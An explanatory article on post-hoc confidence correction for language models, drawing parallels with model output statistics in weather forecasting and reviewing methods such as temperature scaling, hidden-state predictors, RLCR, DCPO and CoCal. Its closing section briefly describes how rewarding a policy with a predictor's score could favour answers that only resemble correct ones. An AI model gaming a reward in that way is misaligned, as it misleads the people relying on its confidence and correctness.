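# Separate confidence correction for language models, and what happens when the model changes

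## What a confidence correction layer is, in language models and in weather forecasting

A confidence correction layer converts a language model's own signal of confidence into a probability that the model's answer is right. Engineers fit the layer on answers that people or automatic checks have already graded, and place it after the model without changing the model's weights or answers. Despite its name, the layer is not part of the neural network. Weather services have used a similar method since the early 1970s, correcting the forecast from a computer simulation of the atmosphere with a separate set of statistical equations. A practical difficulty in both cases is that the underlying model changes often.

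Suppose that a user asks a language model in which year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The model answers "1494" and gives 90% as its confidence. Its operator has a file of earlier history questions with graded answers, and among the answers to which the model attached 90%, only 80% were right. The correction layer therefore outputs 80%. The user sees the same answer, 1494, with a different number beside it. (The answer is right, as it happens. But the 80% describes the whole class of answers that the model gives with 90% confidence, and no single answer can confirm or refute it.)

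The *policy model* is the language model that produces the answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions or outputs. The *raw confidence signal* is the correction layer's input. In the example it is a stated percentage, but it can also be the probability the model assigned to the tokens (words and pieces of words) of its answer, the share of repeated samples that agree, or a measurement of the network's internal activations.

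A confidence signal is easy to get from a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, because the network assigns a probability to the label it chooses. Free text is harder, for three reasons given in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Many different strings can express the same answer, sampling settings and training on human preferences skew the token probabilities, and there are far too many possible texts to add up the probability of every correct one. Practitioners work around these problems by grouping answers that mean the same thing, or by splitting a long answer into separate factual claims and attaching a confidence to each. The paper also distinguishes confidence, the probability that one specific answer is right, from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all possible answers. A correction layer in the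 sense used here outputs a confidence.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

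In an example with ten answers, the model assigns 90% confidence to five and gets four of them right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other five and gets two right.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of answers, weighted by bin size. Here there are two bins:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (5/10) × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

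The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

Brier = [4 × (1 − 0.9)² + 1 × (0 − 0.9)² + 2 × (1 − 0.6)² + 3 × (0 − 0.6)²] / 10 = 2.25 / 10 = 0.225

The one wrong answer at 90% confidence accounts for more than a third of that total. A correction layer would replace 90% with 80% and 60% with 40%, the frequencies in the file. A forecaster who ignored the model's confidence would attach 60%, the overall success rate, to every answer.

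| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence (90% or 60%) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Corrected (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The lazy forecaster gives every answer 60% confidence, and it is perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers are right. But its forecasts are useless because they give a user no reason to trust one answer more than another, and its Brier score is worse than the uncorrected model's. The meteorological equivalent is to always forecast the climatological average. *Statistical postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for severe weather at Deutscher Wetterdienst* (Hess, 2020), which describes the German weather service's system, uses that example to make the same point. Meteorologists therefore want forecasts to be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless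 of the outcome. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) states the goal as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

The AUROC is the same before and after the correction because any map that keeps the answers in the same order leaves it unchanged. A layer that reads only the stated percentage can therefore repair calibration, but it cannot make the model better at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. The corrected ECE of zero is too optimistic, because the map was fitted and scored on the same ten answers. On new answers, some gap between confidence and accuracy would reappear. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, recommends the standard precaution of setting aside a tenth of the data, fitting on the rest,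 scoring on the part set aside, and repeating with a different tenth.

### How far off language models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, fixed their analysis plan in advance and then tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The questions included true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), school science (SciQ), logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT), reading passages from the SAT, and a set of ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, that the models only had to judge. For each question, the model stated a probability between 0 and 1. On average, the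 models stated 88% and were right 79% of the time.

That gap of nine points depends heavily on which questions went into the average. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the science and reading questions, where accuracy was highest, but they tended to be overconfident on the logic puzzles and the ready-made answers. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is a statistical one, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when the questions get harder or easier.

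To vary difficulty while holding everything else fixed, Michael and colleagues built a sixth set, LifeEval. A typical item tells the model that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks for his age at death, and asks how certain the model is that its guess lies within 5 years of the truth. Other items change the sex, the minimum age and the margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. No individual man stands behind the question. The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, and for a guess *k* with margin *r* it is

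p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where qᵢ is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age, and Sᵢ is the chance that a person of the given sex and minimum age reaches age i at all. Even the best possible guess succeeds only some of the time, and that ceiling (56.8% on average) gives each item an exact difficulty.

At a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Because the stated confidence was too high at 1 year and too low at 20, subtracting a fixed amount from it could not correct both errors.

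The models also differed far more in confidence than in skill. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53.0% and 54.0% on LifeEval, but their mean stated confidence was 79.8% and 49.8%. Across the whole set, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with true probability (0.94 against 0.48). Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from remembering the life tables, which are public. An automated judge found clear use of specific actuarial values in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such evidence in only one of 751 answers and still had an ECE of 0.040.

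Stated percentages are a coarse signal, too. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval answers, as people tend to do, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Token probabilities are finer, but the stated percentages were usually slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and the Llama models, where Michael and colleagues could compare the two. That comparison has a limitation, because once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token C becomes very probable whether or not C is right.

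All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact figures describe an older generation. But Hu and colleagues still describe current models as often overconfident when wrong and underconfident when right. They trace part of the problem to scoring that marks answers only as right or wrong, because a guess then always scores at least as well as admitting doubt.

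The figures that pose the most difficulty for a correction layer come from a single model on different questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 93% on the true-or-false trivia, where it got 85% right, and 92% on the science questions, where it got 97% right. A layer trained on the trivia would lower a confidence in the low nineties, while one trained on the science questions would raise it.

### The weather counterpart: model output statistics

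A numerical weather model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere on a grid. It tends to repeat the same errors at particular places. According to Kalnay, this happens because the models have biases, represent the terrain poorly, and miss local influences on the weather. For example, if a station on a valley floor is well below the model's smoothed terrain, the forecast there tends to be too cold day after day. The model's output also omits some things people want to know, such as visibility or the chance of a thunderstorm.

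If a weather model repeats its errors, they can be estimated from past forecasts and corrected. *Model output statistics* (MOS) does this with regression equations fitted to a particular model's past forecasts and to observations. *What is MOS?*, by NOAA, the American agency that runs the National Weather Service, takes its definition from a 1972 paper by Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, in which MOS determines a statistical relationship between the quantity to be forecast and the variables that a numerical model forecasts for a given time ahead. For example, *The use of model output statistics (MOS) to estimate daily maximum temperatures* (Annett, Glahn and Lowry, 1972) relates observed maximum temperatures to the output of two numerical models. According to Dallavalle (2020), a MOS forecast of rain probability replaced the one that forecasters produced by judgement for the whole contiguous United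 States in January 1972.

For a continuous quantity such as temperature the equation is linear:

ŷ = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₖxₖ

Here ŷ is the corrected forecast for one station and the x's are the predictors. Most predictors come from the numerical model, but they can also include recent observations and facts about the place and season. The coefficients c₀ to cₖ minimize the sum of squared errors over the training period. If the only predictor is the model's own temperature forecast, c₀ removes a constant bias and c₁ scales the forecast's variations up or down. More predictors let the correction depend on conditions, so a windy night can get a different adjustment from a still one.

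Statistical correction can greatly reduce forecast error. Kalnay compares 24-hour forecasts of surface temperature at eight American stations in July and August 1997. The raw model had a root-mean-square error of 5.36 K. A regression on the model temperature alone reduced it to 2.67 K, though this was measured on the same data used to fit the regression. Model output statistics (MOS), with more than ten predictors and several years of training data, reduced it to 2.29 K.

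For an event that either happens or does not, the forecast has to be a probability, and a straight line can run below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression bends the line so that it stays inside:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ))

The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that make the recorded sequence of events and non-events most probable. Hess gives coefficients for wind gusts above 13.9 metres per second in Germany, with one predictor, a gust speed that an earlier MOS equation has corrected. One hour ahead, c₀ is −17.74 and c₁ is 1.30, so a forecast gust of 15 metres per second gives a probability of about 85%, and one of 12 gives about 10%. Seven hours ahead, the coefficients are −13.32 and 0.98, and the same two forecasts give about 80% and 17%. These probabilities are closer to 50% because the forecast is less reliable seven hours ahead, which the coefficients reflect because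 they were fitted to the record. Platt scaling, a standard correction for neural networks, uses the same equation with the network's score as the only predictor.

At long range the numerical model has no skill, and Kalnay notes that the MOS forecast then becomes the climatological average. The raw model does worse because it still produces confident-looking forecasts that are unrelated to the actual weather. Similarly, a well-fitted correction whose signal carries no information gives the same probability every time, like the lazy forecaster who always attaches 60%, because it has no basis for varying it.

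Hess reports a rule of thumb that fitting a logistic equation takes at least ten recorded events per predictor, so thirty storms are enough for three predictors. Hourly rainfall above 15 millimetres occurs only about once a year at a given German gauge, so the German weather service pools stations with a similar climate. For the most extreme gusts, it fits one equation for the whole country, and most of the cases come from coastal and mountain stations.

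### Ensembles, and a correction for their spread

One run of a weather model gives one forecast and no indication of how far to trust it. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts made with slightly different starting conditions or physics, and the spread among them indicates uncertainty. The German regional ensemble has 20 members, and the global one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has 50 plus an unperturbed control run. If 15 of 20 members produce rain at a place, the raw probability of rain is 75%. Agreement between repeated samples from a language model similarly indicates how far to trust its answer.

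In a perfect ensemble, the spread of the members would match the typical error of their average. In practice the spread is often too small, especially near the ground and in the first hours of the forecast. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in their review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, attribute this to errors in the model itself and a poor choice of starting conditions. The members differ only in what their designers chose to vary, so they share the simulation's systematic errors, and averaging them cancels only the random part of the error. Hess shows that, as a result, too many observations of hourly rainfall fall outside the range of all the members, and the raw probabilities are too often exactly 0 or 1. Language model researchers would call this ensemble overconfident. Repeated samples from one language model can have the same fault, since a falsehood encoded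 in the weights can appear in every sample.

Ordinary regression can repair the average but attaches the same margin of error to every forecast, which throws away the information in the spread. *Non-homogeneous Gaussian regression*, which Gneiting and colleagues call ensemble MOS, keeps it. The forecast is a normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on the ensemble:

mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, variance = c + dS²

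The X's are the individual members' forecasts and S² is the variance among them. If the members are interchangeable, the mean becomes a + bX̄, where X̄ is their average forecast. The constant c is the predicted variance when all the members agree, and d sets how much that variance increases with S². If spread and error are unrelated, the fitted d is close to zero and the predicted variance is nearly the same for every forecast. "Non-homogeneous" means that the variance can differ from one forecast to the next.

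Gneiting and colleagues chose the coefficients by minimising the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from events to quantities. For any threshold, say 10 degrees, the forecast distribution implies a probability that the temperature will stay at or below it, and that probability has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these scores over all possible thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

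F(t) is the forecast probability that the value is at or below t, y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ t} equals 1 if y is at or below t and 0 otherwise.

They tested the method on two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, using a five-member ensemble and refitting to the most recent 40 days of data. The new forecasts had a root-mean-square error 9% lower and a CRPS 16% lower than an ensemble with the bias removed from each member. Intervals meant to contain two thirds of the observations contained 65.9%. Removing bias alone had left the spread even less adequate than in the raw ensemble. The correction can also narrow the range on individual days. For one airport in British Columbia, it gave an interval of 4.6 millibars when the ensemble's own range was 13.1. The fitted values of d were mostly negligible, partly because several ensemble members were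 nearly identical, so the part of the method that gives it its name contributed little in this trial. Most of the improvement must have come from the better mean and the constant c.

### The structure that both share

The weather equations and the correction layer of a language model have the same four parts.

| Part | Weather forecasting | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Numerical weather model | Policy model |
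| Signal | Forecast variables, ensemble mean and spread | Stated percentage, token probabilities, agreement between samples, activations |
| Fitted map | Linear, logistic or non-homogeneous Gaussian regression | A function from the raw signal to the probability of being right |
| Observed outcomes | Station measurements | Graded answers |

The two fields differ most in the bottom row of the table. Weather stations record the outcome every day whether or not anyone is fitting an equation, but a language model's answer has no outcome to record until someone grades it.

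In both columns, the map estimates the conditional probability that the event occurs, or that the answer is right, given the signal. The estimate comes from one particular model's past signals, paired with their outcomes, and it holds for the future only if new output behaves like the old. Hess states this assumption for MOS and extends it to the measurements, since a new instrument at a station can also shift the record. Kalnay gives practical conditions for meeting it. The training period should be at least several years long, the numerical model should change as little as possible during it, and the equations should then be used only on forecasts from that same unchanged model. According to NOAA's page, MOS cannot account for changes to the model's components, among other things, and the remedy is to derive new equations from a new sample.

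The assumption holds less well when a language model changes than in a typical weather-model upgrade. Michael and colleagues tested models on law-school logic puzzles and dropped every question that at least one model failed to answer in usable form, which left 86 questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence on these averaged 86%, but it got only 36% right. OpenAI's o3 averaged 82% confidence and got 97% right. A correction learned from GPT-4o's answers would have sharply lowered o3's stated confidence on puzzles it almost always solved.

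## Choosing what the layer reads and where it is trained

A correction layer can be a single number fitted to the model's output scores, or a small neural network that reads thousands of the model's internal activations. A developer can instead train the policy model itself to state a calibrated confidence. Designs that use more of the model can detect its errors better, but changing the model can also break them in more ways.

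| Design | Access to the model | Graded answers | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on one output score | Only the score, which an outside customer may have | One graded sample | Almost none |
| Predictor on hidden states | Internal activations, so open weights or the developer's own systems | From 25 in one test to about 246,000 in another | Less than a millisecond per answer |
| Confidence trained into the policy | The right to retrain the weights | Automatic grading of every training answer | A reinforcement learning run, and often longer answers |

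### Maps on a single score

Temperature scaling has only one parameter. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes an unbounded score, called a *logit*, for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit zᵢ by the same positive number T before the conversion to probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

With logits of 2 and 0, the first option has a probability of 0.88. A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the graded outcomes most probable. Changing the temperature doesn't change the answer, because the same option stays in the lead. For free text, the two options can be the words "True" and "False". The engineer asks the model whether its own answer is right and compares the probabilities of the two words. Researchers call this signal P(True).

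With two options, temperature scaling can never move a probability across 50%. That is a serious limit if a model is 88% confident on a set of obscure questions and gets one in twenty right. Platt scaling, which has the same logistic form as the German equations for wind gusts, adds a constant:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Here s is the raw score. If s is the difference between the two logits, setting a to 0 and b to 1/T gives temperature scaling again. A negative a lowers the probability at every score and can take it well below 50%.

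Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function m without assuming a fixed S-shape. It chooses the m that minimises Σ(yᵢ − m(sᵢ))², where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is a step function. Suppose a model gives confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to equal numbers of answers and gets 40%, 55%, 50% and 80% of them right. The middle two rates are out of order, so the procedure pools them, and the corrected values are 40%, 52.5%, 52.5% and 80%. Isotonic regression's flexibility requires more data, because each step depends only on the answers that fall on it.

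Applying a strictly increasing map m to a single score leaves the AUROC unchanged, as in the earlier ten-answer example, because m(s) > m(s′) exactly when s > s′. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because its flat steps turn some ordered pairs into ties.

Temperature scaling over more than two options can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because the corrected probability depends on all the logits. A four-way question with logits 3.1, 0, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.88, and a two-way question with logits 1.9 and 0 has 0.87. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.61 and 0.72, which reverses their order. But an engineer has almost no control over which pairs reverse, because there is only one parameter to adjust.

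A map of one score also treats all questions with the same score alike. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to twelve language models. Both improved calibration overall but often worsened it on groups of questions where the model was already well calibrated. A single curve cannot correct GPT-4o's confidence in the low nineties, which was too high on trivia and too low on science. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which proposes a rival method that intervenes inside the network, also reports moderate or inconsistent gains from temperature scaling. The advantage of these maps is that they need very little. *DiCal* (2026) even learns a temperature without graded answers, by using the pretrained model as a reference.

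### Predictors on hidden states

A correction layer needs more information than one score to rank answers better. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a *hidden state*, a vector of activations that is often several thousand numbers long. A much smaller model can learn which patterns in those numbers correlate with errors. Extra predictors similarly improved Kalnay's temperature forecasts.

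In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and trained a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) to predict whether the answer was right. They fitted a separate forest for each of six models, on multiple-choice questions, on calls to software tools and on one-sentence summaries of scientific papers. They compared the forests with other methods, including histogram and kernel regressions that read only the probability the model assigned to its answer.

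Because a forecaster who always states the overall success rate gets a perfect ECE, Subramani and colleagues scored the methods by their value for decisions. Suppose that a user acts on an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold u, which is high when mistakes are expensive. Their measure is

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers trusted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

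A perfect predictor scores 1 at every threshold. If the model is right half the time, a predictor that always gives 50% averages 0.75 over all thresholds. On tool calls, the best forest averaged 0.88 across the six models, and the single-score regressions averaged 0.78. On multiple-choice questions the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, and on summaries they were almost the same. The forest gained by better telling right answers from wrong ones, since the single-score methods had equal or lower calibration error.

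The forests also needed few labels. On tool calls with the model Gemma 3 12B, forests trained on 25 graded answers outperformed the single-score regressions trained on 1,000. A larger model took almost 16 seconds to write a tool call, and the forest scored it in 0.07 milliseconds. The signal was weak in about the first 40% of a network's layers, strengthened through the middle layers, and levelled off after about 65% of the way through.

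The main restriction is that an outside customer of a commercial model usually cannot see its activations, though its developer always can. The forest is also tied to one network, because the 500th number in a hidden state has no fixed meaning from one model to another, whereas a stated "80%" means the same thing in any model's output.

### Predicting this answer or this question

Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two targets for confidence. *Response calibration* compares confidence with the correctness of a single answer, scored 1 or 0. *Capability calibration* compares it with μ, the share of right answers the model would give if it attempted the question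 indefinitely.

For a confidence attached to the question alone, a simple identity links the two Brier scores:

capability Brier = expected response Brier − average of μ(1 − μ)

If a model solves a question 70% of the time and the layer outputs 70%, the capability Brier score is 0. The expected response Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of it from random sampling. A layer that reads the finished answer can lower the response score because it may detect that a particular attempt went wrong.

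The right training target for the layer depends on the decision it will support. Someone who already has an answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be correct. A system that decides how many attempts to make, or which model to send a question to, needs an estimate of the success rate before any answer is generated.

Yang and colleagues estimated μ from 100 attempts per question, for three models on seven sets of questions. They compared a linear probe on the hidden states of the question with the model's stated confidence, both raw and corrected by isotonic regression. For Olmo 3 7B, the probe had the best capability score on all seven sets. For gpt-oss-20b, the corrected stated confidence matched or beat the probe on all seven. An operator who changes models may therefore need to reconsider which signal the layer reads, as well as refit the layer.

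Running the probe takes less computation than generating one token. Asking the model to state its confidence requires a short extra generation, and measuring agreement between samples requires generating several complete answers. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* similarly divides token-probability estimators into those that reuse the probabilities from the original answer and those that need further passes through the model.

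### Confidence trained into the policy

A policy model that has learned to state calibrated confidence can do so in conversation, where the user sees it beside the answer. Developers don't need to fit and store a second component or match it to the right version of the model. A hidden-state predictor doesn't change what the model writes, so the model can still write "I am certain" beside a corrected probability of 40%.

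This is usually trained during *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic checker marks each one, and the update makes the right answers more probable. GRPO, a common version, measures each answer's reward against the average of its group. The ordinary reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tracked its confidence on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A correction layer that reads such a signal has little variation to use.

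Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn as much as a certainly right one with full confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one also breaks the guarantee, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than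 the 0 for a certainly wrong answer.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. A separate classifier, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, had an ECE of 0.07. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's AUROC was 0.68 and the classifier's was 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR generalises better because the model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, has to keep adjusting its confidence as its skill improves, and uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge its confidence. But after training on mathematics, the classifier ranked mathematics answers better than RLCR (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), with the same ECE. RLCR's written reasoning also uses more tokens, 249 per HotpotQA answer compared with 92 for ordinary RLVR.

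Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes the two conflict. When a model is overconfident, the calibration update makes high-confidence answers less probable, and those answers are also more often correct. Their derivation considers only changes in confidence, and leaves out that a rise in accuracy also narrows an overconfident model's gap. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness alone, and the confidence tokens for closeness to a target halfway between the answer's mark and the average mark of its group. On five mathematics sets, DCPO reduced the ECE of stated confidence from the untrained model's 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR.

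DCPO scores stated confidence by its absolute distance from a target, which rewards stating the target's median instead of its mean. On a question the model solves 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets the highest reward by stating 85%.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. The model gives one probability before it starts thinking, which training compares with the success rate of the group, and another after answering, which training compares with the mark for that answer. These correspond to the capability and response targets. On mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint on the same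 questions they used to report these results, so the absolute figures are somewhat flattering.

Swapping the two targets usually made calibration worse. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the swap raised the ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 on mathematics and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the smaller model, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics but worse on the three unfamiliar sets. The first confidence also needed a warm-up period to itself (400 of 500 steps for the smaller model). Without one, it collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

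### A separate predictor trained on the same answers

Reinforcement learning already produces the large supply of graded answers that a hidden-state predictor needs. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (September 2026), Ni, Bi and colleagues use these answers to train a separate predictor without changing the policy's reward. They call the method CoCal, for companion confidence calibration.

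For each answer, CoCal takes the hidden state of the last token at the language model's final layer and the average of the hidden states over the whole answer. For Qwen3-8B, these total 8,192 numbers. A second network, with four hidden layers, converts them into a value between 0 and 1 and is trained to minimise the squared difference between that value and a target. In the binary version, the target is the checker's mark. In the group version, the target is the group's success rate if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

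The policy trained for 120 steps, with 256 problems per step and eight answers per problem, for a total of 245,760 answers. Ni and colleagues stored the hidden states and marks for these answers and trained the predictor on them afterwards, in the order the policy had given the answers. They compared it with RLCR, with DCPO and with an identical predictor fitted only to fresh answers from the finished policy. The mathematics figures below are averages over five sets. The facts figures come from five sets of factual questions, although all the training was on mathematics.

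| Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Predictor fitted afterwards (group) | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| CoCal (group) | 63.8% | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |

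The binary version of CoCal did slightly better on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. Agreement among samples ranked answers even better, but it requires ten answers to each question and was badly overconfident on factual questions. CoCal's predictor trains in about 15 seconds and adds 0.2 milliseconds per answer. The predictor fitted afterwards needs just as little computation, but collecting the fresh answers for it took 14 hours on one high-end processor.

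CoCal's advantage in calibration on mathematics is modest. On facts it is much larger, even though the predictor had never seen a factual question. The accuracy gap needs more caution. All five mathematics sets count equally in the average, and four of them are competitions with only 30 to 45 problems each. On the fifth, with 500 problems, DCPO and CoCal were level at about 86%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR was within 2 points of CoCal on that set, on both years of AIME and on one of the other two competitions. Other research groups also found smaller losses:

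| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | – |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, simplified DCPO | 78.9 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, simplified DCPO | 83.3 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics sets | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 |
| Ni and colleagues, five mathematics sets | 63.8 | 53.9 | 58.8 |

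The last two rows show different results for DCPO, although they use the same model and the same five sets. Training confidence into the policy can therefore reduce accuracy, but how much depends on the details of the run. Training a separate predictor avoids this risk because it does not change the policy.

These two groups also disagree about whether fitting a predictor afterwards works. Ma and colleagues' predictor reached an AUROC of only 0.575, and they concluded that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations too much for a later correction. But their predictor used statistics of the token probabilities, while Ni and colleagues' used hidden states and reached 0.876. The choice of signal is therefore a likelier explanation for the poor result.

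CoCal's advantage over the later predictor is surprising given standard practice in weather forecasting. Kalnay advises keeping the numerical model as constant as possible during the training period, whereas CoCal learns from a policy that changes at every step. CoCal may have done better because the early policy made more mistakes, which gave the predictor more examples of failure. Ni and colleagues point out that the two sets of training data also differed in other ways, and their experiment does not isolate the cause.

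They also trained predictors on the first 40, 80 or 120 steps of the same run and tested each one on the policy's answers at the other two points. Over the six combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.869 to 0.893 and the ECE from 0.092 to 0.119. Only three of the six resemble an upgrade, in which an old predictor scores a newer policy. In the other three, the predictor had already trained on answers from the earlier stage.

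Ni and colleagues next applied predictors from the ordinary run to policies trained with DCPO and RLCR. Both calibration and ranking improved on the DCPO policy at all three stages and on the RLCR policy at step 40. Results were less consistent for later RLCR policies. They think this is probably because RLCR's written reasoning about uncertainty changes how the model generates text and so shifts its hidden states further.

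All of these policies began as the same Qwen3-8B, so the tests cover further training of one model, not a newly pretrained model or another model family. In many such cases the old predictor could not run. Qwen3-14B supplies 10,240 numbers where the 8B predictor takes 8,192, and Ni and colleagues trained a new predictor for it. A predictor meant to serve several model families first needs inputs that they share.

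A variant of CoCal reads only the question and estimates the success rate before the model answers. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.785, compared with 0.884 for the group version that reads the answer. But the estimate took only 25 to 44 milliseconds, while a full answer in the same setup took about a minute or more.

### The correction inside the network

The policy model already does some confidence correction of its own. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked confidence across the layers of several open-weight models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They found a *confidence correction phase* in the upper layers, where the model adjusts its confidence after its answer has settled. They also found a direction in activation space that affects calibration, and shifting the activations along it reduced the ECE without harming accuracy.

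Training a model to state its confidence appears to work on the same part of the network. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) concludes that the pretrained model already contains the underlying signal, and that training mainly changes how the late layers turn it into a stated confidence.

An external layer that reads output probabilities is therefore a second correction on top of an internal one. If further training alters the internal correction, the external one can become wrong even when the model's knowledge has not changed. Reading hidden states from an earlier point in the model might avoid some of this. Ni and colleagues found similar performance from the middle to the last layers, so an engineer has some choice of where to read, but they did not test whether corrections based on earlier states remain more accurate after the model changes.

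### Rewarding the policy with the layer's score

In CoCal, information flows only from the policy to the predictor. Engineers have a reason to use the predictor's score as a reward for the policy, because the predictor can score answers to questions that no automatic checker can mark. But reinforcement learning would then make high-scoring answers more probable, whether they score high because they are right or because they resemble the right answers in the training data.

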